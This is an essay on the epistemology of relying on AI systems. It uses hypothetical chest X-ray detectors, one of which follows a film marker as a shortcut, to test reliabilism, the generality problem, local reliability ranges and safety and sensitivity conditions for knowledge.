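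Ferrario and colleagues partly guard against this. They count complementarity as strong evidence only if it survives foreseeable changes in the data. In Hospital Two, the doctor and C together would be right only 60% of the time, well below what she scores alone. Ferrario and colleagues also list indicators that bear more directly on C, including external validation and "evidential fit", meaning that the features the AI system uses are relevant to the task. Checking for evidential fit requires some of the transparency that computational reliabilism was meant to do without.

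### The detector that never finds the disease

Vandenburgh's example of a disease that affects 2% of patients can be turned into an objection to process reliabilism. A detector that outputs "healthy" for everyone is right 98% of the time. If justification requires a process that is right at least 90% of the time, a doctor who accepts the detector's outputs has justified beliefs, even though the detector never responds to anything in the film.

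A reliabilist could accept this. Each patient very probably is healthy, and a doctor who knows how rare the disease is can justifiably believe so without any detector. But then the detector's outputs are usually correct only because the disease is rare, and the theory attributes their accuracy to the detector.

Another option is to judge "ill" and "healthy" outputs as separate processes. Suppose A examines 10,000 patients from this population and errs at the same rate on the ill and the healthy. It finds 190 of the 200 ill patients and raises 490 false alarms among the 9,800 healthy ones. Its "healthy" outputs are right 99.9% of the time, but its "ill" outputs are right only 28% of the time, so a doctor who believes an "ill" output is not justified. Overall, A is right 95% of the time, less often than the detector that never finds anyone ill. Judging the outputs separately gives a fairer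 picture of A, but the useless detector's "healthy" outputs still count as 98% reliable.

A better repair is to require that the output change the probability of illness. An "ill" output from A raises that probability from 2% to 28%, multiplying the odds by 19. The useless detector's output leaves it at 2%, so this requirement excludes that detector. But it does not exclude C. If C's error rate in Hospital One is also the same for ill and healthy patients, its outputs change the odds there by the same factor as A's.

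A single accuracy figure also does not show which kind of error a system makes. Grindrod mentions a cancer-detection system whose developers made missed cancers very unlikely but did much less to prevent false alarms. Developers can shift this balance either way, with very different consequences for patients.

### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that one error can be bad enough that a system no longer counts as reliable, even if the error hardly affects its success rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) illustrates the objection with a face-recognition system that has always identified the right suspects and then picks out an innocent person. Humphreys calls such cases "statistically insignificant but serious errors". They matter more when courts have no other evidence, such as DNA, to check the system against.

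Durán takes the objection seriously and answers it with four conditions:

- **Bad luck.** If the error was a random fault, such as a one-off miscalculation, people may go on regarding the system as reliable. To find out, they run the algorithm again under similar conditions. An identical error is strong evidence of a systematic fault.
- **Conditional reliability.** An indicator supports the system only in conditions like those in which it was established. When people began wearing surgical masks, users of face recognition should have suspended their trust until the old conditions returned or a better method was available.
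- **Anti-defeat.** People may keep relying on an indicator unless a better one becomes available that would lead them to give up the belief.
- **Social checks.** Sometimes nobody has thought of the indicator that was needed. NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Here Durán relies on experts to examine critical outputs and, if necessary, overrule the other indicators.

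These conditions are of limited help with C. Running C again on the same film repeats the error, which correctly suggests a systematic fault, but a network like A would normally repeat its errors too. A doctor who moves from Hospital One to Hospital Two should suspend her trust in C, but she can't know this unless she knows that the marker matters. The anti-defeat condition is more useful, because once results on conflict cases are available, a hospital can no longer base its trust in C on overall accuracy.

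Durán concedes that his conditions probably won't cover every case and that they partly put the burden back on human judgement. He also notes that Humphreys gives no way to tell a serious error from an ordinary one. Seriousness seems to matter more for what a doctor should do than for whether her belief is justified. A 5% chance of error might be acceptable in a research survey but not when she is deciding whether to send a patient home. Seriousness also doesn't distinguish C from A, since they make the same number of errors in Hospital One and each can miss an infection.

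Generative AI raises a similar worry because it can produce "hallucinations", outputs that are wrong but superficially plausible. Some argue that the way these models work makes hallucinations inevitable. In *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, Rathkopf (2025) replies that such arguments define hallucination only by what happens inside the model, without reference to the part of the world it is supposed to describe. His examples of successful use include AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and GenCast, which forecasts the weather. In both cases, scientists build theory into the training and use confidence measures to screen out likely errors, which limits the risk.

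For a reliabilist, screening changes the process, because scientists no longer believe every output. Whether screening helps depends on what the model's confidence is based on. C's outputs can't be screened this way, because C gives only a verdict based on the marker, with no confidence attached. Another model weighs the marker together with a mediocre lung reading. If a doctor accepts its verdict only when the two features agree, she is right in about 98% of the accepted cases in Hospital One and about 75% in Hospital Two, where she would be right in 50% of cases without screening. The lung reading makes the screening useful, but the model's confidence in the accepted cases in Hospital Two is still the 98% it learned in Hospital One.

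### Reliability without any sign of it

The best-known objections to reliabilism involve people who form beliefs by a reliable process without knowing that they do. In Laurence BonJour's 1980 example, Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain matters but has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. In Keith Lehrer's 1990 example, a surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Truetemp has no idea why he has these beliefs and never checks them. BonJour concludes that Norman's belief is not justified, and Lehrer that Truetemp does not know the temperature.

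Some reliabilists accept that Norman is justified and distrust the intuition that he isn't. Goldman could instead hold that Norman's belief is unjustified even though his clairvoyance is reliable. His 1979 paper already required that a justified believer have no other reliable process available that would have led him to drop the belief. In 1986 he argued that Norman should have reasoned that, if he were clairvoyant, he would have found some evidence of it by now.

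Bertrand, with his unexplained app, is in much the same position as Norman, even if the app is perfectly accurate. Computational reliabilism doesn't obviously exclude him from having justified beliefs, because Durán's definition requires the system to be reliable but doesn't require the user to know anything about the indicators of its reliability. Grindrod's demand for positive reasons does exclude him.

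The doctor in Hospital One is in a better position because she has seen an accurate report that C is right 95% of the time on the hospital's films. She is therefore using a reliable process and has good reason to think it reliable, so reliabilism still counts her as justified when Grindrod's demand is added. A critic who denies that she is justified must argue that Hospital One's films are the wrong cases for measuring C's reliability, or that her justification also depends on what the detector responds to.

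## Over which cases reliability is counted

Whether Hospital One's films are the right cases depends partly on how we describe what the doctor does. Suppose she reads "ill" on detector C's screen and accepts it. She has trusted a machine, a medical detector, detector C, C in Hospital One and, in this case, C on a film where the marker matches the patient's condition. This event happened only once, so it has no success rate of its own. All five descriptions are true, but each groups the event with a different set of other events, and the share of true beliefs varies from set to set.

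The generality problem arises because every process token (a single event) belongs to many process types (kinds of event), and only types can be reliable in their own right. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, use the example of Smith, who sees a maple tree through the window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. Smith's belief results from perception, from vision and from vision in good light, and these types may differ in reliability. Conee and Feldman called reliabilism "radically incomplete" without a rule for choosing the relevant type. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, list Conee and Feldman's requirements for such a rule: it must not be ad hoc, it must fit reasonable judgements about which beliefs are justified, and it must not bring in notions foreign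 to reliabilism.

In 1985, Feldman described two ways that a choice of process type can fail. If the type is so narrow that it contains a single event, it is perfectly reliable when the belief is true and perfectly unreliable when the belief is false. If the type is too broad, it covers both justified and unjustified beliefs, and reliabilism gives them all the same status.

Detector C illustrates both. Suppose nine tenths of the films it examines come from Hospital One. Its overall success rate is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%, but other groupings of the same films give very different rates.

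| How the films are grouped | C's success rate |
|---|---|
| All films together | 90.5% |
| By hospital | 95% in One, 50% in Two |
| By whether the marker matches the patient's condition | 100% if it matches, 0% if it conflicts |

If the threshold for justification is again 90%, grouping all the films together makes doctors in both hospitals justified, even though C does no better than a coin toss in Hospital Two. If Hospital Two's share of the films rose above one ninth, the overall rate would fall below 90%, and doctors in Hospital One would lose their justification although nothing had changed there.

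### Three rules for choosing the type

In 2006 Juan Comesaña proposed that the believer's evidence should determine the type. A belief that p based on evidence E belongs to the type "believing p on the basis of E", and it is justified if that type is reliable. Comesaña argues that every theory of justified belief needs some notion of basing a belief on evidence, so reliabilists may use it too. Buijsman holds that when a user simply accepts an output, the user's evidence is that the AI system gave that output. The doctor's belief then belongs to the type "believing that a patient is ill because C's output was 'ill'", which is the same in both hospitals.

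A doctor with more evidence uses a narrower type. If our doctor also relies on the report of C's accuracy on Hospital One's films, her type differs from that of a colleague in Hospital Two who has no report, but not from that of a colleague there who has read the same report and wrongly assumes that it applies. If the evidence is only what appears on the screen, doctors who use A and doctors who use C may share a type, although the detectors rely on different features. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, objects that Comesaña's rule ignores how a believer gets from the evidence to the belief.

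Lyons holds that two belief-forming events belong to the same type if they involve the same algorithm with the same parameter values. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Multiplying by consulting a table, by repeated addition and by the digit-by-digit method taught in schools uses three different algorithms for one task. Parameters are psychological variables, such as lighting and attention, that affect the processing in accordance with general laws. A difference in what the belief is about does not by itself create a new type. For example, recognising dogs and recognising cats use the same algorithm if no injury could destroy one ability without the other.

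Lyons writes about human psychology, though he allows that a process might extend across several people. If C's computation counts as part of the doctor's process, the process of believing C is of a single type across both hospitals and all films, because C checks for the marker in the same way every time and no step depends on whether the marker matches the illness. Lyons accepts this kind of result for a birdwatcher who uses one algorithm for all species but identifies some much more reliably than others. On his view, her beliefs can all be equally justified, including those about the species she gets wrong.

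By the same reasoning, C's correct and incorrect outputs in a given setting would justify beliefs equally well. Lyons doesn't settle how well, because he treats the choice of environment as a separate problem. A process might yield mostly true beliefs beside some rocks but not a few feet away, and he sees no obvious general answer to whether it counts as reliable beside the rocks. The two hospitals are different environments, so his rule leaves open whether C is reliable.

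James Beebe's rule of 2004 does separate the hospitals. Beebe starts with a type T of events that solve the same problem by the same algorithm in the same kind of cognitive system. He then divides T by any factor F that changes the chance of a true belief:

P(true belief | T and F) ≠ P(true belief | T)

The relevant type is the broadest one that contains the event and can't be divided further by any factor that affects reliability. Vision, for example, would normally be divided by whether the light is good but not by the day of the week.

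For C, the hospital is one such factor, since it splits the 90.5% into 95% and 50%. But the films have to be divided further, because whether the marker matches the patient's condition splits each hospital's films into those C always gets right and those it always gets wrong. After that, no factor can change the rate. The doctor's 1,900 true beliefs in Hospital One therefore come from a perfectly reliable process, and her 100 false ones from a perfectly unreliable one. All her true beliefs are justified and none of her false ones are, so justification adds nothing to truth. Dutant and Olsson argue that, in general, Beebe's rule either fails to pick out a definite type or counts a belief as reliably formed exactly when it is true.

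Beebe might want to exclude "the marker matches the patient's condition" because it refers to the right answer, but a more ordinary factor could have the same effect. If one careless technician had taken all 100 of the conflicting films and no others, dividing the films by technician would also give 100% and 0%. Dutant and Olsson consider restricting the rule to natural kinds, the categories science uses, and find serious problems with that too.

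Some philosophers look to ordinary speech for the type instead. In a 2013 study, Jönsson showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and asked how a character had come to believe something. As Beddor reports, more than half of the participants chose the same verb for 12 of the 16 prompts. In a follow-up, judgements of a process's reliability correlated strongly with judgements of how justified the belief was. Buijsman expects people to describe an AI system's user as believing something because the AI says so. That description is even broader than "believing C", and a person could apply it correctly without knowing that C follows a marker.

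### Buijsman's local range

Buijsman keeps the type broad and narrows the range of evaluation, the set of cases over which we count the type's successes. His premises are that people can get justified beliefs from AI systems and that almost every such system is unreliable over all the inputs it could receive. An image classifier, for example, will accept random static and usually can't answer "I don't know". It can also misclassify realistic pictures. Buijsman cites a 2019 study by Alcorn and colleagues of a model that recognised vehicles perfectly in their typical positions but misclassified 97% of possible poses, mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Since he thinks narrower types won't solve the problem, he concludes that only some of the cases within a type should count.

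A reliabilist could reply that the relevant cases are those a system meets in use, and hospitals don't give their detectors random static. Buijsman has an example that better answers this reply, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial programs that classified people as men or women from photographs of their faces. By Buijsman's account, accuracy was around 99% for white men but as low as 65.3% for other groups. These figures describe programs of that time, but the philosophical point doesn't depend on current figures.

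Suppose someone used such a program equally often on white men and on the group with the worst results. Its overall accuracy would be about 82%. If justification required 90% accuracy, the user would not be justified in believing any of its outputs, even those about white men. Buijsman finds it more plausible that the user is justified in believing the outputs about white men but not those about the other group. To get this result, he assesses the program's reliability on each face by its successes on similar faces.

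His range has two limits. The limit on inputs admits only cases that resemble the actual one, and computer scientists have ways to measure the resemblance. In an example he gives, the distance between two inputs x and x′ is the sum of their differences over all variables k, each divided by that variable's typical spread:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of variable k from its median. On a loan application, dividing the difference in each variable by its MADₖ keeps differences in income from swamping differences in age. Only plausible changes to the input count, so the range for a photograph of a face excludes faces with a third eye.

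Under the limit on content, we count only cases in which the belief is, or should have been, of a similar kind. To evaluate the output "hammer", we count the pictures that the system labels "hammer" and the pictures that show a hammer, so missed hammers count against the system. This limit is useful because a system may recognise teapots well and printers badly, so its accuracy across all objects would be a poor guide to its reliability on either.

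Buijsman adds that the range must be reasonably large and that we must choose it without looking at where the process succeeds. Otherwise we could make any process count as reliable by leaving out its failures.

He sets aside the question of which times count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the temporality problem. Frise raised it in 2018 with examples such as weather forecasting, which has improved over the years. AI systems can also get worse without changing. Buijsman mentions programs that predicted demand well until the pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks. C would deteriorate in the same way if Hospital One changed its labelling practice, and a reliabilist would have to decide whether C's earlier successes still counted.

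### Detector C within the local range

For C's output "ill" in Hospital One, suppose that C's errors fall equally on ill and healthy patients. Of 2,000 patients, 1,000 are ill. C finds 950 of them, misses 50, and also calls 50 healthy patients ill. The content limit keeps all three groups, 1,050 patients in total, and drops the 950 healthy patients whom C correctly clears. C is right about 950 of the 1,050, or about 90%, so it still just meets a 90% threshold. On the same assumption, A also scores about 90%, while B scores 60%.

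That calculation uses only Hospital One's films, but the distance function compares films by how they look, regardless of where they were taken. If the two hospitals' films look alike, a film from Hospital One will have many close neighbours from Hospital Two. If the range includes equal numbers from each hospital, and half of Hospital Two's films carry a marker, C's score falls to about 57%.

C's reliability falls further if we also count films whose marker has been changed. Compared pixel by pixel, adding a letter alters one small patch of a film, whereas another patient's film differs almost everywhere. A film's closest neighbour may therefore be the same film with the marker added or removed. C is right about exactly one version of each film, so its reliability is 50% if both versions count equally.

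With the content limit, C does even worse. An ill patient contributes a marked film that C gets right and an unmarked film that it gets wrong. A healthy patient contributes a marked film that C gets wrong, but the unmarked film is not counted because C correctly calls it healthy. If there are as many ill patients as healthy ones, C is right about only one film in three. A and B keep their earlier scores because they ignore the marker. C's scores of 50% without the limit and one third with it are the same as in Hospital Two, because giving every patient both a marked and an unmarked film also removes the link between marker and illness.

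Buijsman's treatment of the beak-spot example gives mixed guidance on whether a changed marker is a plausible change. He would not count beaks with a spot of another colour, partly because the bird's process uses red and partly because a green spot isn't plausible. If a process's use of a cue were enough to hold that cue fixed, C's marker would be held fixed too, and so would every other shortcut. Plausibility is the better test. A changed marker is plausible because technicians forget markers and hospitals change their labelling practices, whereas the spots on beaks stay red.

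But plausibility comes in degrees. If we give altered markers only the weight that mismatches have in Hospital One, C's score is again about 90%. It falls to one third only if we give both versions of each film equal weight. Buijsman doesn't say how to choose between these weightings, so his proposal can support either verdict on C.

Machine-learning researchers face a similar choice when they test whether a model is robust. Grote and colleagues describe a definition on which a robust model performs fairly steadily under the changes one can reasonably expect in its context, and the accuracy it may lose depends on how serious errors are. A reliabilist could also use reasonable expectation to choose the range of cases. If the hospital needs a detector that will keep working when staff change their labelling, films with altered markers belong in the range, and C is unreliable. If the labelling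 practice is fixed and the detector will never be used elsewhere, there is much less reason to include those films.

### Yellow barns and wrong sums

In 2006, Henderson and Horgan argued against counting reliability locally by imagining two people, Athena and Fortuna, in a district full of barn façades where every yellow building happens to be a real barn. Athena has long experience of barns and judges by their general appearance, so the façades often fool her. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, a yellow one, and now believes that any yellow building is a barn. Only Athena seems justified, even though many of her beliefs about which buildings in the district are barns are false and Fortuna's are true.

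Henderson and Horgan infer that reliability must hold "transglobally", over a wide range of possible worlds. Athena's skill would work in most of them, but Fortuna's rule would not. This requirement would also count against C in Hospital One, since the marker plays the same role for C as yellow does for Fortuna. But it seems too strict. Peter Graham replied in 2014 that perception often isn't reliable over such a wide range, as with birds that detect mates by beak colour alone.

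Buijsman thinks Fortuna is probably unjustified because a change in a barn's colour is small and plausible. She would miss barns of other colours, and those misses count against her under the content limit. He thinks Athena can be justified if the district is small, because her range then extends to ordinary barns outside it. If the district is large and varied enough to fill the whole range, she is not justified, although she may not be to blame for trusting her eyes. The hospital counterpart would be a large region where many healthy patients had old scars that looked like infection. Doctors there who relied on A would lack justification, even though A reads lungs well everywhere else.

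Lyons's example of a person who adds numbers when asked to multiply them shows why reliability shouldn't be counted over too small a range of cases. Among positive whole numbers, m + n equals m × n only when both are 2. The person correctly concludes that 2 × 2 is 4, but Lyons considers the belief unjustified because the same procedure fails for every other pair. Beebe's rule would isolate 2 × 2 and count the procedure as perfectly reliable there. Buijsman's range has to include similar problems. Even if each number may vary by only one, the range contains nine problems, and the person gets one (11%) right.

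This argument is less effective against C, because C is correct on 95% of the films in Hospital One, not just on a single lucky input. Anyone who denies that C is reliable must also count films that Hospital One rarely produces, or films from elsewhere.

### Whether a trained shortcut succeeds by accident

Buijsman also requires that a process be reliable non-accidentally, a condition he takes from Graham. Graham thinks Fortuna's rule is defective because it works by sheer luck. His theory explains non-accidental success by a process's history. Natural selection or learning can preserve a process because it has produced true beliefs, and producing true beliefs is then its function. For Graham, justification depends on how reliable the process is in normal circumstances, meaning those in which it acquired that function. Athena's skill developed through long experience with barns, while Fortuna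 adopted her rule after seeing a single barn.

If C's developers trained it on films from Hospital One, its history resembles Athena's more than Fortuna's. C learned to rely on the marker because doing so gave correct answers in training, and it now works in the same conditions. By Graham's standard, its success there doesn't look accidental. Buijsman similarly says that the gender classifiers' high accuracy on white men was no accident, because developers had trained them mainly on white men's faces. If Fortuna had spent years in the district checking her judgements, and the yellow rule had survived, her success would not be sheer luck either.

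But, as with the beak spot, the link between the cue and what it indicates also matters. If nurses in Hospital One mark the films of patients with a cough, there is a reason to expect the marker to keep working with new patients, but there was no such reason for the lettering in the Covid-19 datasets.

Selection by training therefore doesn't by itself make success non-accidental. The correlation that training exploited also needs a cause that persists where people use the system. The Covid-19 detectors would fail this condition in an ordinary hospital, since nothing there would keep the lettering correlated with the diagnosis. C would meet it in Hospital One as long as the nurses kept to their practice, so the condition doesn't exclude every shortcut. Buijsman rejects using training data to define normal circumstances, because developers can overlook common cases. He mentions classifiers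 that misread stop signs with a few pieces of tape on them. He leaves a full account of non-accidental reliability for future work.

It is also doubtful that history should carry so much weight. Imagine a copy of C that follows the marker because of a programming error. In Hospital One it gives the same outputs as C on every film, yet on Graham's view only C's success there has the right kind of history. Beddor raises a similar doubt with the case of Noramoon, whose species has evolved reliable clairvoyance. She is born without the ability, but exposure to radioactive waste an hour after her birth gives her an even more reliable form of it. Beddor is inclined to think that her beliefs are as justified as those of a relative who was born clairvoyant, though he allows that the evolution of her species might still matter indirectly. If a lucky origin doesn't undermine the justification of Noramoon's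 beliefs, it can't be all that is wrong with Fortuna's, and the right kind of history may not be enough to justify the doctor's belief in C.

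## Correct answers that could easily have been wrong

Suppose that the doctor in Hospital One is justified in believing detector C after all. C's output is "ill", she accepts it, and the patient is ill. Her belief is justified and true, but it may still not be knowledge, because a justified belief can be true for reasons unrelated to its justification.

Bertrand Russell's stopped clock is an example of a correct answer that could easily have been wrong. A woman looks at a clock that has stopped at twelve. It happens to be noon, so she forms a true belief about the time, but the hands would have pointed to twelve whenever she looked.

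In Gettier's own two cases, someone infers a truth from a falsehood that he justifiably believes. An obvious repair is to require that knowledge not rest on a falsehood. This would deny knowledge to a doctor who reasons that C has found an infection in the lungs and that the patient must therefore be ill, but not to a colleague who relies only on C's record and has no opinion about how it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives a more general counterexample. James sees a robot dog in a field, which looks exactly like a real one, and believes that there is a dog there. His belief is true only by luck, because a real dog is hidden a few feet away. Yet he arguably infers nothing, since he simply trusts his eyes.

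### Safety and sensitivity

Two other proposals concern what the person would have believed if things had been different. In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed a sensitivity condition, which says that someone knows that p by a certain method only if she would not have believed p by that method had p been false. A doctor who accepts whatever a detector reports therefore knows that a patient is ill only if the detector would not have output "ill" had the patient not been ill.

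A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. An "ill" output supports a safe belief if the patient is ill in every similar situation (a "close possible world") where the detector gives that output. Only situations with the same output matter, so the ill patients C misses don't make its "ill" outputs unsafe, although they count against C in Buijsman's local range. The woman with the stopped clock fails both conditions. If she had looked a minute later, she would still have believed that it was noon.

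A belief can be safe without being sensitive. Suppose the doctor knows from detector A that her patient is ill. It follows that nobody has hacked the hospital's records and replaced a healthy patient's film with a fake. Her belief that this hasn't happened is insensitive, because she would still hold it if it had. Nozick therefore has to say that she knows her patient is ill but doesn't know something that obviously follows from it. The safety condition avoids this result as long as such hacking is a remote possibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* describes this as safety's main advantage.

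Sensitivity also doesn't apply to mathematics, because a true sum could not have been false. Safety seems to have the opposite problem, since a belief that can't be false is trivially safe. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard deals with this by also considering other propositions that the same method could easily have led the person to believe. In Lyons's example, a person who adds when asked to multiply gets 2 × 2 right, but the same method would have led him to believe that 2 × 3 is 5.

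Defenders of safety disagree about how much error it allows. Timothy Williamson allows no false belief in any close world, and Sosa's 1999 version is equally strict. Pritchard requires the belief to be true in all the very close worlds but only in most of the other close worlds. All three treat safety as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge, and a belief can be safe even if no competence produced it.

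### Luck inside the process

Vandenburgh uses these ideas to argue that a machine-learning model can give its users justification without knowledge. He imagines a Covid-19 detector that is accurate in use but relies partly on the space above the patient's shoulders. Users are justified in believing its outputs because it is highly accurate. But that space has nothing to do with infection, so a correct output depends on how the patient happened to be positioned.

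This resembles a Gettier case, though Vandenburgh points out a difference. Reading clocks is a good method, and the woman's bad luck comes from her surroundings, which happen to contain a broken clock. A shortcut is a method that itself depends on luck. He therefore suggests that some such models are more like purely statistical evidence, as in the Blue Bus case. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence of whose it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. Someone who blamed the company for every such crash would usually be right, but she wouldn't know that it was responsible for any particular one, because its share of the buses has no direct bearing on which bus was involved.

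The comparison works best for a detector that outputs "healthy" for everyone because the disease is rare, and less well for C. Blue Bus's share of the traffic would be the same whichever bus had caused the crash, but the marker in Hospital One usually varies with the patient's condition. If nurses mark the films of patients who cough, the marker is evidence about the individual patient, like testimony from a fallible witness. If the marker shows only where a film was taken, as the lettering in the Covid-19 datasets did, it is much closer to a statistic about a group.

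Sensitivity gives a similar result. Under the nurses' practice, if the patient had been healthy, she would probably not have coughed, so C would probably not have called her ill. But if every film from a hospital carries the same lettering, a detector that relies on the lettering would have given the same output whether or not she was ill.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) extends the comparison with Gettier cases to language models that take correct actions but explain them incorrectly. It concludes that such outputs are accurate by luck. This seems to require the further premise that the incorrect explanation reflects how the model arrived at the action. If a model arrives at the right action by a reliable process and then misdescribes that process, the action could not easily have been wrong, even though the explanation is false.

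### An irrelevant input that does no harm

Safety also doesn't require a model to ignore everything irrelevant. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It receives x along with a second number y, also 0 or 1, which has no causal connection with x. The model calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers "x = 1" if z is greater than 0.5, and "x = 0" otherwise.

| x | y | z | Answer |
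|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | x = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | x = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | x = 1 |

When both numbers are 1, y raises z from 1 to 1.3, so a tool that measures each input's contribution could reasonably list y as a factor in the answer. But y never moves z across the threshold. The model is right on every possible input, so none of its answers could have been wrong.

A small change to the formula would let y cause errors. If the model calculated z = x + 0.6y, it would get 0.6 when x is 0 and y is 1, and would wrongly answer "x = 1". Its correct answer when both numbers are 1 would then be unsafe, because with y still 1 it would have given the same answer even if x had been 0.

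The same distinction applies to X-ray detectors. If a marker slightly raises a detector's confidence but can never overturn the verdict supported by the lung features, it doesn't make the detector's verdicts unsafe. A saliency map might still highlight the marker. Vandenburgh concludes that such a map is only defeasible evidence of a problem, and he recommends using it to find similar inputs on which the model might be wrong.

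### When a conflict case is near

Because C relies on the marker, the doctor's belief is unsafe if her patient could easily have been healthy and still had a marked film. This is clearly true in Hospital Two, where half the patients with markers are healthy. In Hospital One it depends on how the mismatches arise. If a technician could easily have marked the wrong film, every patient is at risk of a mismatch, and even C's correct "ill" outputs don't give the doctor knowledge. Under the nurses' practice, her patient might easily have had a harmless cough instead of the illness, and the nurse would still have marked the film. A conflict case would be remote only if something made it hard for a healthy patient to receive a marker, and the 5% mismatch rate suggests that nothing does.

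But A is also wrong about 5% of patients. Under strict versions of safety, a single close case of error rules out knowledge, so A's correct outputs might seem no better than C's.

The answer depends on which patients A gets wrong. Suppose its false alarms occur only when an old scar looks like an infection. If a patient has a typical infection and no scar, A could have wrongly classified her as ill only if her medical history had been quite different, so her doctor's belief is safe, even on the strict versions of safety. If she has both an infection and a misleading scar, the belief is unsafe, because A would have classified her as ill even without the infection. In that case, A gives doctors knowledge about many, but not all, of the patients it gets right.

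If A's errors were random instead, with a 5% chance of error on every film, all its correct outputs would be in doubt, because each would differ from a wrong one only by a chance fluctuation inside the detector. Pritchard's tolerance for some errors wouldn't help, because a situation that differs only by such a fluctuation is very close. The same applies to B if its mistakes vary from one reading to the next. Its correct outputs then don't give knowledge either, although it relies on the lungs. Both an unreliable competence and a shortcut can therefore make correct outputs unsafe, so a failure of safety doesn't show which of the two a detector has.

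### Fake barns and adversaries

A detector that consistently uses the right features can also fail to give knowledge if its surroundings are bad enough. The model is a case Goldman published in 1976, the source of the barn façades in Henderson and Horgan's example. Henry drives through a county full of façades that look exactly like barns from the road. By chance he looks at the only real barn in the county and believes that it is a barn. His eyesight is good and he is right, but most philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a façade.

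Vandenburgh treats this as a case of distribution shift. Henry's way of recognising barns works on ordinary roads, but the mix of things he meets has changed. Vandenburgh's medical example is a detector that distinguishes Covid-19 patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS for Covid-19. Where SARS is very rare, the detector's correct diagnoses can be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct Covid-19 diagnoses are unsafe, because each patient could easily have had SARS and received the same diagnosis.

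People may face the same problem without a detector. Vandenburgh suggests that if enough photographs on a social media site are fake, nobody can know that any particular one is genuine without further evidence.

Vandenburgh handles deliberate attacks in the same way, arguing that they threaten knowledge only if they are likely where people use the system. Attackers can sometimes change a classifier's answer by altering a single pixel, and some researchers conclude that a model that can be fooled this way can't be getting its answers for the right reasons. Vandenburgh replies that people can be fooled too. A zoo could paint mules to look like zebras, but visitors to ordinary zoos still know that the animals they see are zebras. A hospital could therefore protect its doctors' knowledge by keeping attackers away from its films, without making the detector any harder to fool. Where developers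 can't secure the inputs, as with bot detection on social media, he allows that the model itself may have to withstand attacks.

This is plausible, but it fits awkwardly with what Vandenburgh says about shortcuts. A model that identifies gulls by the water behind them would also call a warbler over water a gull. He counts the model's answers as unsafe for that reason, even though users may never see such a picture. A one-pixel attack changes the picture far less, yet he treats it as a remote possibility unless attackers are around.

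If likelihood decides both cases, the gull model can give knowledge in places where warblers hardly ever appear over water, and C could give knowledge in a hospital that almost never marked a healthy patient's film. If small changes count however unlikely they are, few neural networks will give anyone knowledge. Vandenburgh could reply that the bird and its background vary separately, so changing one without the other is a natural change, while an adversarial attack is not. But he concedes in a footnote that where an animal lives affects what is behind it.

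### The measure of closeness

These disputes would be easier to settle if there were an agreed measure of how close two situations are. Vandenburgh gives two reasons why the difference between the inputs, which computer scientists can calculate, is not a suitable measure. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, the situation would have been almost the same, but nearly every pixel of the film might have changed. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's film with an exact copy of an infected patient's, the two images would be identical although the situations were very different.

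Hornischer (2026) proves in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that requiring robustness within a fixed distance can rule out every detector except those that call everyone ill or no one. Suppose that a trustworthy output must be robust, meaning that whenever the system gives it for one input, it also gives it for every realistic input within a distance ε. Suppose too that we can turn any realistic X-ray into any other through a series of realistic X-rays, each less than ε from the one before. If the detector outputs "ill" for the first X-ray, it must do so for the second, and therefore for the third, and so on to the last.

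Safety is a weaker requirement, because neighbouring films may receive different outputs as long as every "ill" output is true. But only a perfect detector would change its output exactly where the illness begins, so some correct answers about borderline patients will remain unsafe.

Hornischer considers two solutions. One is to let ε vary by input and become as small as necessary. This is too lenient, because typical neural-network classifiers would count as robust however badly their developers had trained them. The other is to give similar inputs more weight and require only that the output stay the same for a large enough share of them, such as 70%. Hornischer regards this as a promising start.

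Vandenburgh also suggests that a possibility is close if its probability, given the model's output, exceeds some threshold. If that were the only test and the threshold were 3%, a detector that called everyone healthy would give safe answers about a disease that affects 2% of patients. This result is odd for a theory meant to exclude merely statistical evidence. Sensitivity handles this case better, because the detector would have called a patient healthy even if she had been ill.

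The test would also depend on how we describe the errors. In Hospital One, if the errors fall equally on ill and healthy patients, 5% of the "ill" outputs are false for both A and C. If we count "the patient is healthy" as one possibility, it is above the threshold for both. But if A's false alarms came from five kinds of scar, each accounting for 1% of its "ill" outputs, and we counted each kind separately, every one would fall below the threshold. This is the generality problem again, applied to kinds of possibility instead of kinds of process.

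Williamson thinks that whether two cases are similar enough to count as close depends partly on whether we would say that the person knows, so closeness can't be defined independently of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he therefore doesn't offer safety as a recipe for deciding particular cases. His position is reasonable for a theory of knowledge, but it doesn't give a hospital much help in finding out whether C's outputs are safe.

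### Whether relying on a tool requires knowledge

Vandenburgh thinks that a model deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. He relies on the common but disputed view that people should believe only what they know, and he cites the view that they need knowledge before they act on a claim or stop investigating it. In the Blue Bus case, the company's 80% share isn't enough reason to punish it or to stop looking for witnesses. Similarly, he says, we shouldn't trust a person who makes up 10% of what she tells us, even if she knows the rest.

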